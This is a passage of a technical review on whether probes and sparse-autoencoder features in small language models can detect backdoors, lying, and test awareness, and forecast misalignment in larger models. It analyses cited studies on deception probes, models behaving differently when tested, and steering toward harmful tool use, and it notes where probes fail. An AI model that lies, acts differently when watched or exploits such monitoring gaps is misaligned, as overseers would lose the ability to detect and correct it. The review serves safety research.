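How persistent a backdoor is, however, is separate from how easily it can be read. Even a backdoored model with 360 million parameters has clearly different activations when the trigger is present. In one study that compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, the defection probe's average AUROC barely changes from 8 to 32 billion parameters. The SAE classifier gets worse over the same range, but model size may not be the cause, because the SAE for the 8-billion-parameter model had about four times as many features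 as the other two. Small models therefore seem suitable for developing detectors, as long as someone then runs them on the large model itself.

The signals that predict behavior without a trigger might depend more on model size. Kortukov and colleagues cite Hanna and Ameisen (2026), who found that larger models are better at planning ahead internally, although mid-sized models already plan the rhyme of a couplet. If a small model plans less, a probe would have less to detect before the model acts.

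## Deception and test-awareness probes across model sizes

Defection probes are meant to detect planted backdoors, while other probes are meant to detect lying or signs that a model can tell a test from real use. Several researchers have run these other probes on models of different sizes. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) separated honest from deceptive answers in Llama-3.3-70B with an AUROC of 0.999. We can't tell from one large model at what size such a signal first appears, and the two deception studies that vary model size seem to contradict each other.

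### Why the deception studies disagree

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested four Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each model wrote short persuasive arguments for one answer to a multiple-choice question, and arguments for wrong answers counted as deceptive. The researchers then trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token to distinguish deceptive arguments from arguments for correct answers. The probe's accuracy was at chance in the 1.5-billion-parameter models, 70% to 80% in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter chat models, and about 90% in the larger reasoning model.

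Kumar trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3 and found an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size, including 1 billion parameters.

| | Boxo and colleagues | Kumar |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, 1.5B to 14B | Gemma 3, 1B to 27B |
| What counts as deceptive | Arguing for a wrong option | Answering under an instruction to give a false answer |
| Prompts for honest and deceptive cases | Same wording, different option | Different system prompts |
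| Smallest model | About 50% accuracy | AUROC 0.999 |
| Largest model | Up to 80% accuracy | AUROC 1.000 |

The prompts probably explain most of the conflict. Boxo and colleagues use the same template whether the option is right or wrong, and it always allows the model to put persuasion ahead of accuracy. A probe can separate the two cases only if the model's activations reflect which option is correct. A small model that can't identify the correct option isn't being deceptive when it argues for the wrong one, so probe accuracy may rise with size simply because larger models can answer more of the questions. Researchers could check this by testing each model only on questions it answers correctly when asked directly.

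In Kumar's main dataset, one system prompt instructs the model to answer factual questions honestly, and the other instructs it to give deliberately false answers. Any model that encodes its instructions will process the two cases differently, even if it can't answer the question correctly.

The labels also differ in quality. When Boxo and colleagues asked models to argue for wrong options, 66.5% of the responses from the smallest Qwen model counted as deceptive, compared with 79.2% from the largest. They filtered out arguments that did not follow the instructions, which should remove much of this noise but may leave less usable data for small models. They also report accuracy rather than AUROC, though that alone could hardly reduce a near-perfect probe to chance performance.

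### A probe for the instruction to lie

Kumar found direct evidence that the Gemma probes respond to the instruction to lie. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" answers still contained the correct one, so the model had apparently failed to lie. The probe gave these answers almost the same scores as the successful lies. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROCs were 0.998 for successful lies and 0.999 for failed ones, and in the 27-billion-parameter model they were 1.000 and 0.998.

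The probe's AUROC on the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.998, higher than a probe that detected only successful lies could reach. About 41% of the model's deceptive answers were failures. If a probe scored those like honest answers, it would rank them above an honest answer half the time, and its AUROC could be at most 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5, or about 0.80.

The check for failed lies is crude because it only searches for the expected answer as a string of text. One reply correctly said that the musical *South Pacific* is set in World War II, but it was counted as a lie because it did not contain "WWII". Such errors put some replies in the wrong group, although they seem unlikely to explain why the two groups' scores are so similar.

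In all four models, the AUROC passes 0.98 within the first fifth of the network, which also suggests that the probes detect the instruction. Kumar excludes the first 30% of layers when choosing the best layer, to avoid detecting the system prompt, but later layers can still carry information about the prompt.

Kumar points out that the probe might be detecting an intention to deceive, which would be present whether or not the lie succeeded. Such a probe could still help detect when somebody has told a model to lie. But the worrying case for forecasting misbehavior is a model that lies without instructions, and none of these examples cover it. Kumar also planned a dataset in which models deliberately failed tests of ability, but filtering left at most one usable example per model.

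### Transfer between kinds of deception

If the probes found a general representation of deception, a probe trained on one kind of lie should detect others. Kumar tested this with two more datasets. In one, the model plays a character who has to deceive somebody, and in the other, its stated answer contradicts its estimated belief. The table gives the AUROC for probes trained on one dataset and tested on another.

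| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| False answers → contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → false answers | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs → false answers | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
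| Contradicted beliefs → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

Each of these probes has an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the kind of deception it was trained to detect. On other kinds, several scores are close to chance and some are far below it. At 27 billion parameters, the probe trained on false answers has an AUROC of 0.147 on contradicted beliefs, which means it usually scores deceptive responses lower than honest ones. The defection probe's scores were also reversed for some backdoors.

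Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow, but it is safer to conclude only that transfer is unreliable at every size. The average of the six scores rises slightly over the three smaller sizes, then falls from 0.58 at 12 billion parameters to 0.42 at 27 billion. If we reverse every score below 0.5, the averages from the smallest model to the largest are 0.63, 0.70, 0.64 and 0.67, with no clear trend.

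Kumar also rejects the idea of a single deception direction because the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, gives an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. This argument is weaker than the one from transfer because the direction of greatest variation need not be the one that best separates lies from honest answers. In addition, a linear probe that reaches 0.998 uses only a single direction.

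Another apparent effect of size comes largely from the choice of layer. When Kumar told the models to answer like a pirate, a poet or one of six other characters, the probe's average AUROC was 0.759 at 4 billion parameters and 0.485 at 27 billion. In the larger model, a probe trained on four of the styles reached 0.983 on the other four, which Kumar credits to the more varied training data. However, this experiment also moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe with no training on styles already averaged 0.92. Most of the improvement therefore came from the change of layer.

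### A power law for test awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability might behave well only during tests, so developers want to know when it will appear. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) report that evaluation awareness grows as a power law with model size, based on 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They claim that this "enables forecasting deceptive behavior in future larger models".

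The study builds its probes from 203 pairs of contrasting texts, such as the question "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" answered "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. At each layer, it computes a difference-of-means direction from these pairs and uses it to score 400 other prompts, half from tests and half resembling ordinary use. For each model, it keeps the layer whose AUROC is furthest from 0.5 and plots that distance against the number of parameters.

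Under a power law, each tenfold increase in size multiplies the distance by the same factor:

distance = a × Nᵇ

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, and a and b are constants. As an invented example, if the distance is 0.1 at 1 billion parameters and 0.2 at 10 billion, then a is 0.1 and b is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the distance cannot exceed 0.5. The curve reaches this ceiling when N⁰·³⁰¹ = 5, at about 210 billion parameters. At a trillion parameters, the curve gives a distance of 0.8 and therefore an AUROC of 1.3, which is impossible.

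The curve must therefore bend before it reaches the ceiling, and a fit to small models does not show where. One remedy is to measure the gap between the two groups of prompts' average scores in standard deviations, which has no upper limit. If the scores in both groups are bell-shaped with equal spread, AUROCs of 0.6 and 0.7 correspond to gaps of 0.36 and 0.74. If the gap keeps growing at that rate, the AUROC reaches 0.86 at 100 billion parameters and 0.99 at a trillion. The original power law gives 0.90 at 100 billion. Both curves pass through the same two points, so those points can't be used to choose between them. Chaudhary and colleagues publish a smoothed trend line without an exponent, so readers can't use it to calculate a forecast for a given size.

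Using the AUROC's distance from 0.5 also counts a reversed probe as evidence of awareness. An AUROC of 0.3 gives the same distance as 0.7, even though at 0.3 the supposed "test" direction points toward ordinary use. The distance is a defensible measure of whether the activations contain any information that separates the prompts, but a poor measure of whether models of different sizes represent the idea of a test in the same way.

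Choosing the best layer on the same 400 prompts used for the final score inflates that score, but probably not enough to create the trend. With no real signal, the AUROC at a single layer would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.03. The largest difference would be about 0.07 across 26 independent layers (the depth of Gemma 3 1B) and 0.08 across 62 (the depth of Gemma 3 27B). Neighboring layers are similar, so the actual inflation is smaller. The inflation matters most for models that score close to chance.

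The choice of models is a more serious problem. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the Qwen models because their results looked anomalous and other researchers had reported that Qwen's training data included some benchmarks. Their appendix shows that awareness does not increase with size in the Qwen models. The claim that the law holds across families is much weaker if a family was excluded because it broke the pattern. They name ten models outside Qwen rather than 15, and only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes. The score for GPT-OSS-20B also changed substantially with the chat template.

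### Tests of the power law on other models

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied the same kind of probe to 11 models, using the same contrasting pairs and test prompts. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or ordinary use. The depth in the table is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

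| Model | Best probe AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
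| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

As model size increases, the probe's score rises and falls in Qwen2.5 and declines in Gemma 2. The highest score is in a model with 1 billion parameters. Manek found no sign that the models had memorized the test prompts, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen. These results show that the law fails in other families, but they do not overturn the original measurements, because Manek tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 rather than Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1.

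The best layers in the two largest Qwen models raise doubts about what the probe detects. In Qwen2.5-14B, a depth of 0.021 is the first of 48 layers. Manek records activations at the input to each layer and averages them over the prompt, so this probe seems to depend on little more than which words the prompt contains. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models represent the context more abstractly and sooner, but a difference in the prompts' vocabulary seems more likely.

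Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a larger sweep in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asking 37 open models to judge whether chat transcripts came from tests. Performance rose by only about 0.07 AUROC for each tenfold increase in size. Training a base model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, while people scored 0.819 in earlier work. Their probes, like Manek's, scored highest in Llama 3.2 1B, at 0.860, so that surprising result at least seems reproducible.

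### Whether the probes detect a test or its format

Benchmark questions usually look different from chat requests; for example, they often have lettered options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests of similar length. When she rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark format, without presenting them as a test, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so layout seems to matter more than style.

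When Devbunova trained a probe on both formats in both contexts, the error rate on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. This probe also classified all the conversational test prompts correctly. But those prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from a single dataset and were shorter than the other texts. An opening line on its own gives a model little reason to think it is being tested, so the probe may have learned to recognize the dataset instead.

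This criticism applies less to how Chaudhary and colleagues build their direction, because their pairs contrast different answers about testing instead of contrasting benchmarks with chats. It still applies to how they score the direction, because the test prompts and ordinary prompts they use differ in wording and layout.

There is also evidence that information about the context survives rewording. Nayan and colleagues trained probes on one set of labeled prompts and tested them on rewritten versions of others. The probes' AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even though the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's own answers fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. However, the rewrites kept the subject of each question, so the probes could have used the subject rather than the context.

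*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) provides a harder test, using a model built to show test awareness without mentioning it. The best of its ten probes predicted the model's awareness marker with a median AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.661 over four benchmarks. Directions built from contrasting texts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, but one of them reached 0.931 on a single benchmark, so success on one test set can be misleading.

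### What a readable signal says about conduct

Even a probe that detects what it is meant to detect may not predict a model's behavior. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, the probe at the best layer separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the models' responses to 1,000 test prompts. Prompts with more test-like activations were hardly more likely to lead the model to mention a test. The strongest rank correlation at any layer was below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no better than the correlation for random directions.

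Steering the activations toward the test side had a clearer effect, raising the judge's score by up to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. So the direction can influence what these models write, although its value on a prompt without steering only weakly predicts their output.

Heidari and colleagues also found something closer to a precursor in the Olmo3 training checkpoints. The probe could already detect the distinction in the base models, although less than 1% of their responses showed signs of awareness. However, base models rarely comment on their situation at all. The probe's accuracy and the rate of responses showing awareness both rose after supervised fine-tuning, so the probe did not indicate in advance when that rate would rise.

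Comparing models gives no more support for a forecast. Across the 11 models Manek tested, the correlation between the probe's AUROC and the accuracy of the model's answers is about −0.09. In the Gemma 2 family, the 2-billion-parameter model recognized tests better than any other model in the study, while the 27-billion-parameter model was close to guessing.

Nayan and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation (−0.11) between the probe's score and a model's ability to identify test transcripts. Among their six measures of awareness and related behavior, only one of the 15 pairs had a significant correlation. Models that were better at identifying test transcripts in their answers were less easily swayed by the framing of a harmful request (−0.79), and model size did not explain this. The useful predictor of safety behavior was therefore a test of outputs, which requires no access to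 activations.

The framing experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that models behave well only when tested. Averaged over 35 models, compliance with harmful requests was 18.0% without framing, 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said the situation was real. A model can distinguish the two contexts internally and still comply less often in both.

A readable signal in a small model therefore shows what information the model could use, but not whether that model or a larger one will act on it. Absence of the signal would be more informative, because a model can't adapt its behavior to a distinction it doesn't represent. But a failed linear probe doesn't prove absence, and the signal is already readable in models with 1 billion parameters or fewer. To forecast behavior, researchers would have to measure how differently models of each size behave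 in tests and in ordinary use, then check whether probe scores in the smaller models predict that difference in the larger ones.

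## How one feature can be matched across models of different size

Researchers can use a small model's feature to anticipate misaligned behavior in a larger model only if they can identify the same feature in both. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token with a list of 4,096 numbers and Llama-3.1-70B uses a list of 8,192, so the cosine similarity between a direction in one model and a direction in the other is undefined.

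Feature directions can't be compared directly even between models of equal width, because the orientation of a residual stream is arbitrary. Suppose a model's villain direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Someone could rotate all the activations so that this direction became (0, 0, 1), then adjust the weights to compensate, and the model would write exactly the same text. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0 even though they represent the same feature. Feature numbers can't be used to match features either. The toxic persona is #10 in GPT-4o because of its place in one ranking, and a feature's position in an SAE's dictionary depends on the random values used to start training.

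In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) show that a steering vector can fail in another model of the same width if its orientation is ignored. They steered Llama-2-7B with vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same width. On questions about corrigibility (whether an AI accepts correction), Llama 2 gave the corrigible answer a probability of 63.8% without steering. Adding the Llama 3.1 vector unchanged lowered this probability to 56.0%. Translating the vector with a linear map before adding it raised the probability to 91.4%.

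### Repeating the same contrast in each model

A researcher can define the feature by a procedure, such as taking the difference in mean activation between villain and neutral passages, and repeat that procedure in every model. This avoids comparing the resulting directions, which differ in width. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used this approach for checkpoints of one model, and Vetter and colleagues ran the same search with SAEs in four models.

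This subtraction always produces a direction, even in a model with no grasp of villainy. If each model writes its own passages, the contrast also depends on the model's ability. A small model's evil answers may be crude threats, while a large model's may be subtle manipulation. Giving every model the same human-written passages removes that difference, but it measures how a model processes text about villains, which may not match how it writes as one.

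### Carrying a direction across with a linear map

The other main approach translates a direction from the small model's space into the large one's. The researcher runs both models on the same ordinary text, records a pair of activation lists for each passage, and fits a table of numbers W and an offset b by least squares:

large activation ≈ W × small activation + b

The direction carried over to the larger model is Wd divided by its length, where d is the direction in the small model. The offset b cancels because a direction is a difference between two activations, and the mapping adds b to both.

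Suppose the small model represents each token with two numbers and the large one uses three. W turns (1, 0) into (0, 2, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0, 1). A villain direction of (0.6, 0.8) becomes 0.6 × (0, 2, 0) + 0.8 × (1, 0, 1) = (0.8, 1.2, 0.8), or (0.49, 0.73, 0.49) after dividing by its length. If the researcher separately finds a villain direction of (0.6, 0.8, 0) in the large model, the two directions can now be compared, and their cosine similarity is 0.87.

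No direction in the small model maps to (1, 0, −1), however, because every output of this W has equal first and third numbers. Maps between real models have the same limit. Gemma 2 2B uses 2,304 numbers per token and Gemma 2 9B uses 3,584, so a map from the smaller model leaves at least 1,280 dimensions of the larger one uncovered. If the larger model represents some new kind of deception in those dimensions, no feature mapped from the smaller model will detect it.

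Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, measured how much a map between two models' activations preserves. They ran text through about three-quarters of the layers of Gemma 2 2B, mapped the activations to a similar relative depth in Gemma 2 9B, and used the larger model's remaining layers to finish the prediction. The loss was 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the smaller model alone and 2.36 for the larger one, so the combined model typically gave the correct next token about 40% of the probability that the larger model gave it. The same test worked better on two GPT-2 models, where the loss was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the smaller model alone.

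Transferring individual directions between models had mixed results. Chen, Merullo and colleagues transferred vectors that make Gemma answer in a particular language. These worked well for some languages, usually the more common ones, and poorly for others. In GPT-2, features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, whereas features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. A villain persona concerns meaning, so a failed transfer would be weak evidence that the larger model lacks one.

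Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*. They matched layers of the same two Gemma models by relative depth and fitted the map on text similar to the training data. A vector for mentioning dogs, mapped from the smaller model to the larger one, made the larger model turn a sentence about religion into one about a dog-catcher. This is good evidence that some simple features transfer.

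Their broader evidence is less convincing. On multiple-choice tasks, they steered the larger model with its own vector and then with the carried one, and correlated the model's preferences in the two cases across questions. But the correlation would be perfect even if neither vector did anything, because the same model would be answering the same questions. Correlating the changes in preference that each vector caused would be a better test. Their formula for the carried vector also adds the offset b, which is unrelated to the behavior.

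Bello and colleagues also fitted a linear map between SAE dictionaries for the two models, each with 16,384 features, and cite its total error of about 114 as support for their hypothesis. If every direction in the dictionary has length 1, as is usual, two unrelated dictionaries would give almost the same error. The fit has 3,584 free coefficients for each column of 16,384 entries, so it would account for 22% of the squared length by chance and leave an error of √12,800, or about 113. They report much larger errors for random matrices, but this may only be because those matrices had larger entries.

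Fitting the map on the same contrasting texts that defined the concept, as Huang and colleagues often did, can make success automatic. With fewer texts than the 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B's list, least squares can normally match every text exactly, so the carried direction equals the target model's own direction regardless of what the two models have in common. Huang and colleagues also report a more informative result, that a map fitted on texts about one concept works for others. In addition, they report that vectors from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters can steer one with 7 billion.

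According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) got mixed or negative results with linear maps and mainly used a nonlinear network instead. Maps between model families seem to work even less well. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a newcomer's first project, which used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, found strong transfer within families and weak transfer between them.

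### From 8 billion parameters to 70 billion

The most careful test so far concerns harmful use of tools, which are outside programs that a model can run by writing a command. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) gave models requests such as filtering out job candidates from poor neighborhoods. In each smaller model, they built a direction from the activations just before the answer, giving more weight to prompts that led to more harmful commands. They then transferred the direction to a larger model of the same family, using a map fitted on 1,024 harmless prompts. Because the fitting used no harmful prompts or labels, it avoids the leak in Huang and colleagues' method.

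The table gives results for prompts that included an instruction to refuse unethical requests. The first two columns are rates of harmful commands without steering, and the others are changes in percentage points.

| Models | Smaller model, unsteered | Larger model, unsteered | Smaller model, own direction | Larger model, carried direction | Larger model, own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
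| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | 0% | 0% | +76.5 | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 2.9% | 0.8% | +6.3 | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 53.9% | 4.4% | +19.7 | +27.5 | +76.8 |

A direction carried over from a small model can clearly change the behavior of a model up to nine times larger, even one that had given no harmful commands in 800 responses. In Qwen, it worked far better than the larger model's own direction, perhaps because the larger model misbehaves too rarely to supply good examples. The direction's effect in the small model roughly predicted its effect in the large one, though three pairs of models are too few to establish a pattern.

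The effect of steering did not predict how often the larger model misbehaved without it. Steering along the direction changed the behavior of the two Llama models by similar amounts, but without steering the smaller one misbehaved twelve times as often. A developer who watched only the smaller model would have greatly overestimated the danger in the larger one.

It is also unclear to what extent these are the same directions. The Qwen map kept only 24% of the original direction's squared length, but steering worked as well as before. The Ministral map predicted the larger model's activations most accurately but had the smallest effect. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a direction built from shuffled labels raised harmful commands by 46.5 points, while the transferred direction raised them by 27.5. Much of the effect in this model may therefore depend little on which prompts had led to harm.

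### Shared dictionaries and shared texts

A crosscoder needs no separate map, because its dictionary already pairs a direction in model A with one in model B for every feature. The relative lengths of the pair can be expressed as a share:

share of A = length in A / (length in A + length in B)

Lengths of 3 and 3 give A a share of 0.5, so the feature is common to both models, while lengths of 9 and 1 give A a share of 0.9, so the feature belongs mainly to A. If one model's activations are much larger overall, a researcher has to rescale them first, or shared features will look exclusive to that model.

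*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* applies a crosscoder to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It reserves 5% of the dictionary for features that can represent only one of the models, since ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features. To test the shared features, it translates persona vectors from Llama to Qwen by finding the features whose Llama directions are most similar to the vector and averaging their Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter users much as the original did in Llama. Both models have about 8 billion parameters, so this is evidence that features can be matched across architectures, not across sizes.

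Persona vectors did not correspond closely to single features. The feature closest to the evil vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with it, so following one crosscoder feature across models of different sizes would track just part of what the evil vector measures.

A model can have a concept even if the crosscoder doesn't place a feature for it in the common part of the dictionary. For example, the crosscoder put a feature for Chinese government narratives in Qwen's part, but Llama could still have learned about those narratives without having a matching direction for them. So an "exclusive" feature of a large model is poor evidence that smaller models have nothing similar.

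Ordinary crosscoders have another drawback for precursor tests. They determine whether a feature is active from the average of the two models' scores, so a score of 0 in the small model and 4 in the large one gives a joint score of 2. A researcher would have to score the small model separately to learn whether the feature is active there.

Features in two models can be matched by comparing the texts that most activate them, even if the models don't share an activation space. The researcher runs a large set of texts through both models and counts how many of the 100 that most activate one feature are also among the top 100 for the other. With a million texts, two unrelated features would share 0.01 texts on average, so even five in common would be striking. Vetter and colleagues matched features more loosely, by comparing written descriptions, and consider Gemma 3 27B's jailbreak feature similar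 to GPT-4o's toxic persona feature.

Two features from different models can activate most strongly on the same texts and still differ in important ways. One might detect that a passage contains a villain, and the other that the model is about to write as one, yet both could peak on the same villain's monologue. Correlating their activations over all the texts, including those with weak activation, would reveal some of these differences, and a steering test would reveal more.

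### Putting steering strengths on one scale

Suppose steering two models along matched directions produces misaligned answers 10% of the time in the first and 40% in the second. We can conclude that the second model is more susceptible only if we know that both were steered with the same strength and at comparable layers.

A natural rule is to match layers by relative depth, so that layer 16 of 32 corresponds to layer 40 of 80. Bonás and colleagues instead used a probe to select the layers, which were about 81% of the way through the smaller Llama and 98% of the way through the larger. Steering so close to the output may affect the model's word choice more than its plans. Selecting the best layer also gives deeper models more chances to do well by luck, so the layer should be chosen using prompts that are not used in the final test.

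Moskvoretskii and colleagues set the size of the push as a fraction of the average activation's length, while Bonás and colleagues measure how much a model's activations normally vary along the direction and use multiples of that spread. Pushes that are equal on one scale can differ on the other. For example, if two models have activations of average length 100, but the spread along the villain direction is 2 in the first and 5 in the second, a push of 10 is 10% of the length in both. It is five spreads in the first model but only two in the second, where ordinary prompts sometimes produce a shift that large. Reporting both numbers would make it easier to see whether a model has left its normal range.

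Even on a common scale, researchers can choose different strengths. The comparison between the carried direction and the larger Llama's own direction used pushes of four and eight spreads, so the 49-point gap partly reflects the difference in strength. Vetter and colleagues plot each model's strengths as a share of the highest one they tried. This makes the curves easy to compare by eye, but the scale then depends on the maximum the researchers chose rather than on a property of the model.

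Applying the same limit on incoherent answers to each model, such as the 10% that Wang and colleagues use, keeps a damaged model from being counted as misaligned. In Huang and colleagues' test on questions about coordinating with other AIs, Llama-3.1-8B gave the target answer a probability of 20.1% without a vector, 33.2% with a vector transferred from Llama 2, and 50.9% in a control that replaced the fitted map with a random one. The control's higher score may not show misalignment, because a model that could no longer understand a two-choice question would also score about 50%.

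Under the same coherence limit, a larger model may still reach a higher misalignment rate because it stays coherent under stronger steering, even if it responds no more strongly to weak steering. The smallest amount of steering that produces, say, 5% misaligned answers is a better measure of how close a model is to misbehaving.

Random directions are a necessary control but an easy one to beat. They changed the rate of harmful commands by at most 1.63 points in Bonás and colleagues' larger models, whereas the direction built with shuffled labels performed well in Llama. Unlike a direction built from real prompts, a random direction mostly misses the few directions along which a model's activations vary. A matched feature should therefore also have to beat a direction built with shuffled labels.

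### When features split or merge

An SAE with more features tends to divide broad concepts into narrower ones. When *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reserves 1% or 3% of the dictionary for exclusive features, it finds Qwen's broad feature for Chinese government narratives but misses some of the narrower ones. At 5%, it also finds separate features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. These narrow features are less stable, each appearing in only two of three training runs with different random seeds. So a feature can seem to emerge in a larger model when only the dictionary or the seed has changed.

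Splitting can also make a feature seem to weaken. Suppose a small model has one villain feature with an average activation of 0.6. In a larger dictionary, it splits into features for film villains (0.2), jailbreak characters (0.3) and cruel advisers (0.1). A researcher who follows only the jailbreak feature will see activation halve, although the total is unchanged. If several features merged instead, the combined feature would seem stronger.

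When features differ between a small model and a large one, it is hard to tell whether the models or their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are responsible. In Gemma 2 9B, three features each produced misaligned answers more than 30% of the time, through megalomaniac declarations, rigid views on gender and calls for mass mobilization respectively. In Gemma 3 27B, a single jailbreak feature dominated, even though its SAE dictionary has twice as many features. The larger model may have a more unified persona, or the two SAEs may divide similar activations differently. Keeping dictionary size in proportion to the model's width would remove one difference, but Vetter and colleagues' SAEs ranged from 32 to 49 features per residual-stream dimension.

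Chen, Merullo and colleagues used the map to turn a small model's SAE into a starting point for training the larger model's SAE, which cut the computation by 30% to 50% at high accuracy. Feature 500 in the new SAE then starts as a translation of feature 500 in the old one, and the features moved less during training than they did from a random start. Feature numbers would therefore regain some meaning across the two models, although the new SAE might also keep divisions from the old one that don't suit the larger model.

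When tracking a precursor across models, it is safer to follow a group of related features, or a difference-of-means direction, which doesn't require a dictionary. Whether two models share a feature is then a matter of degree. Two directions match well if they activate on the same texts, have high cosine similarity after one model's activation space is mapped to the other's, and produce the same behavior when used for steering. If they pass only one of these tests, an apparent trend across models may come from measuring different things.

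### A forecast across a series of models

In a convincing test, researchers would settle every choice of method on small models, then predict the results for a larger model before measuring them. Insecure code is a suitable training set because it seems to misalign large models more than small ones. At each size, the researchers would fine-tune one copy of the model on insecure code that the user did not request, one on the same code when the user explicitly requested it, and one on secure code. Every copy would get the same number of examples and updates, and each fine-tuning run would be repeated with several random seeds.

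The villain direction comes from the same fixed passages in every model, at the same relative depth, and a linear map between neighboring sizes checks that the directions correspond. The researcher then takes three measurements:

- The **rise** is the average projection on ordinary prompts, minus the average in the secure-code copy, divided by the standard deviation in the secure-code copy. An AUROC would be a poor substitute because it can't exceed 1, which is also a problem for the test-awareness power law.
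- The **rise needed** is the smallest push, in the same units, that makes 5% of the secure-code copy's answers misaligned while at most 10% are incoherent.
- The **misalignment rate** comes from at least 3,000 answers per model, including answers to prompts that resemble the training data. If none are misaligned, the true rate is probably below 0.1%.

The researcher forecasts that more than 5% of answers will be misaligned once fine-tuning raises the projection by the threshold amount. This assumes that fine-tuning and steering have similar effects at the same projection, which may be false. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice misaligns even small models, so the researcher can test the assumption on them first and correct the threshold if necessary.

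In the invented results below, both features rise by about 0.5 each time model size triples. The researcher extends the trends from the four smaller models and publishes the forecast before fine-tuning the largest one. Feature A is a true precursor, and feature B is a false one.

| | 1B | 3B | 9B | 27B | 81B, forecast | 81B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | above 5% | 11% |
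| A: rise, code not requested | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| A: rise, code requested | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A: rise needed | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| B: rise, code not requested | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| B: rise, code requested | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| B: rise needed | 6.0 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Features A and B rise equally steadily with model size, so that trend alone is not enough to identify a precursor. B rises just as much in the copy trained on insecure code that the user requested. Such training does not usually cause broad misalignment, so B probably responds to the code itself. B's rise also stays far below the amount needed to change behavior. Feature A stays low in the copy trained on requested code. Its rise first exceeds the amount needed to change behavior between 27 and 81 billion parameters, and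 the misbehavior appears in the same range.

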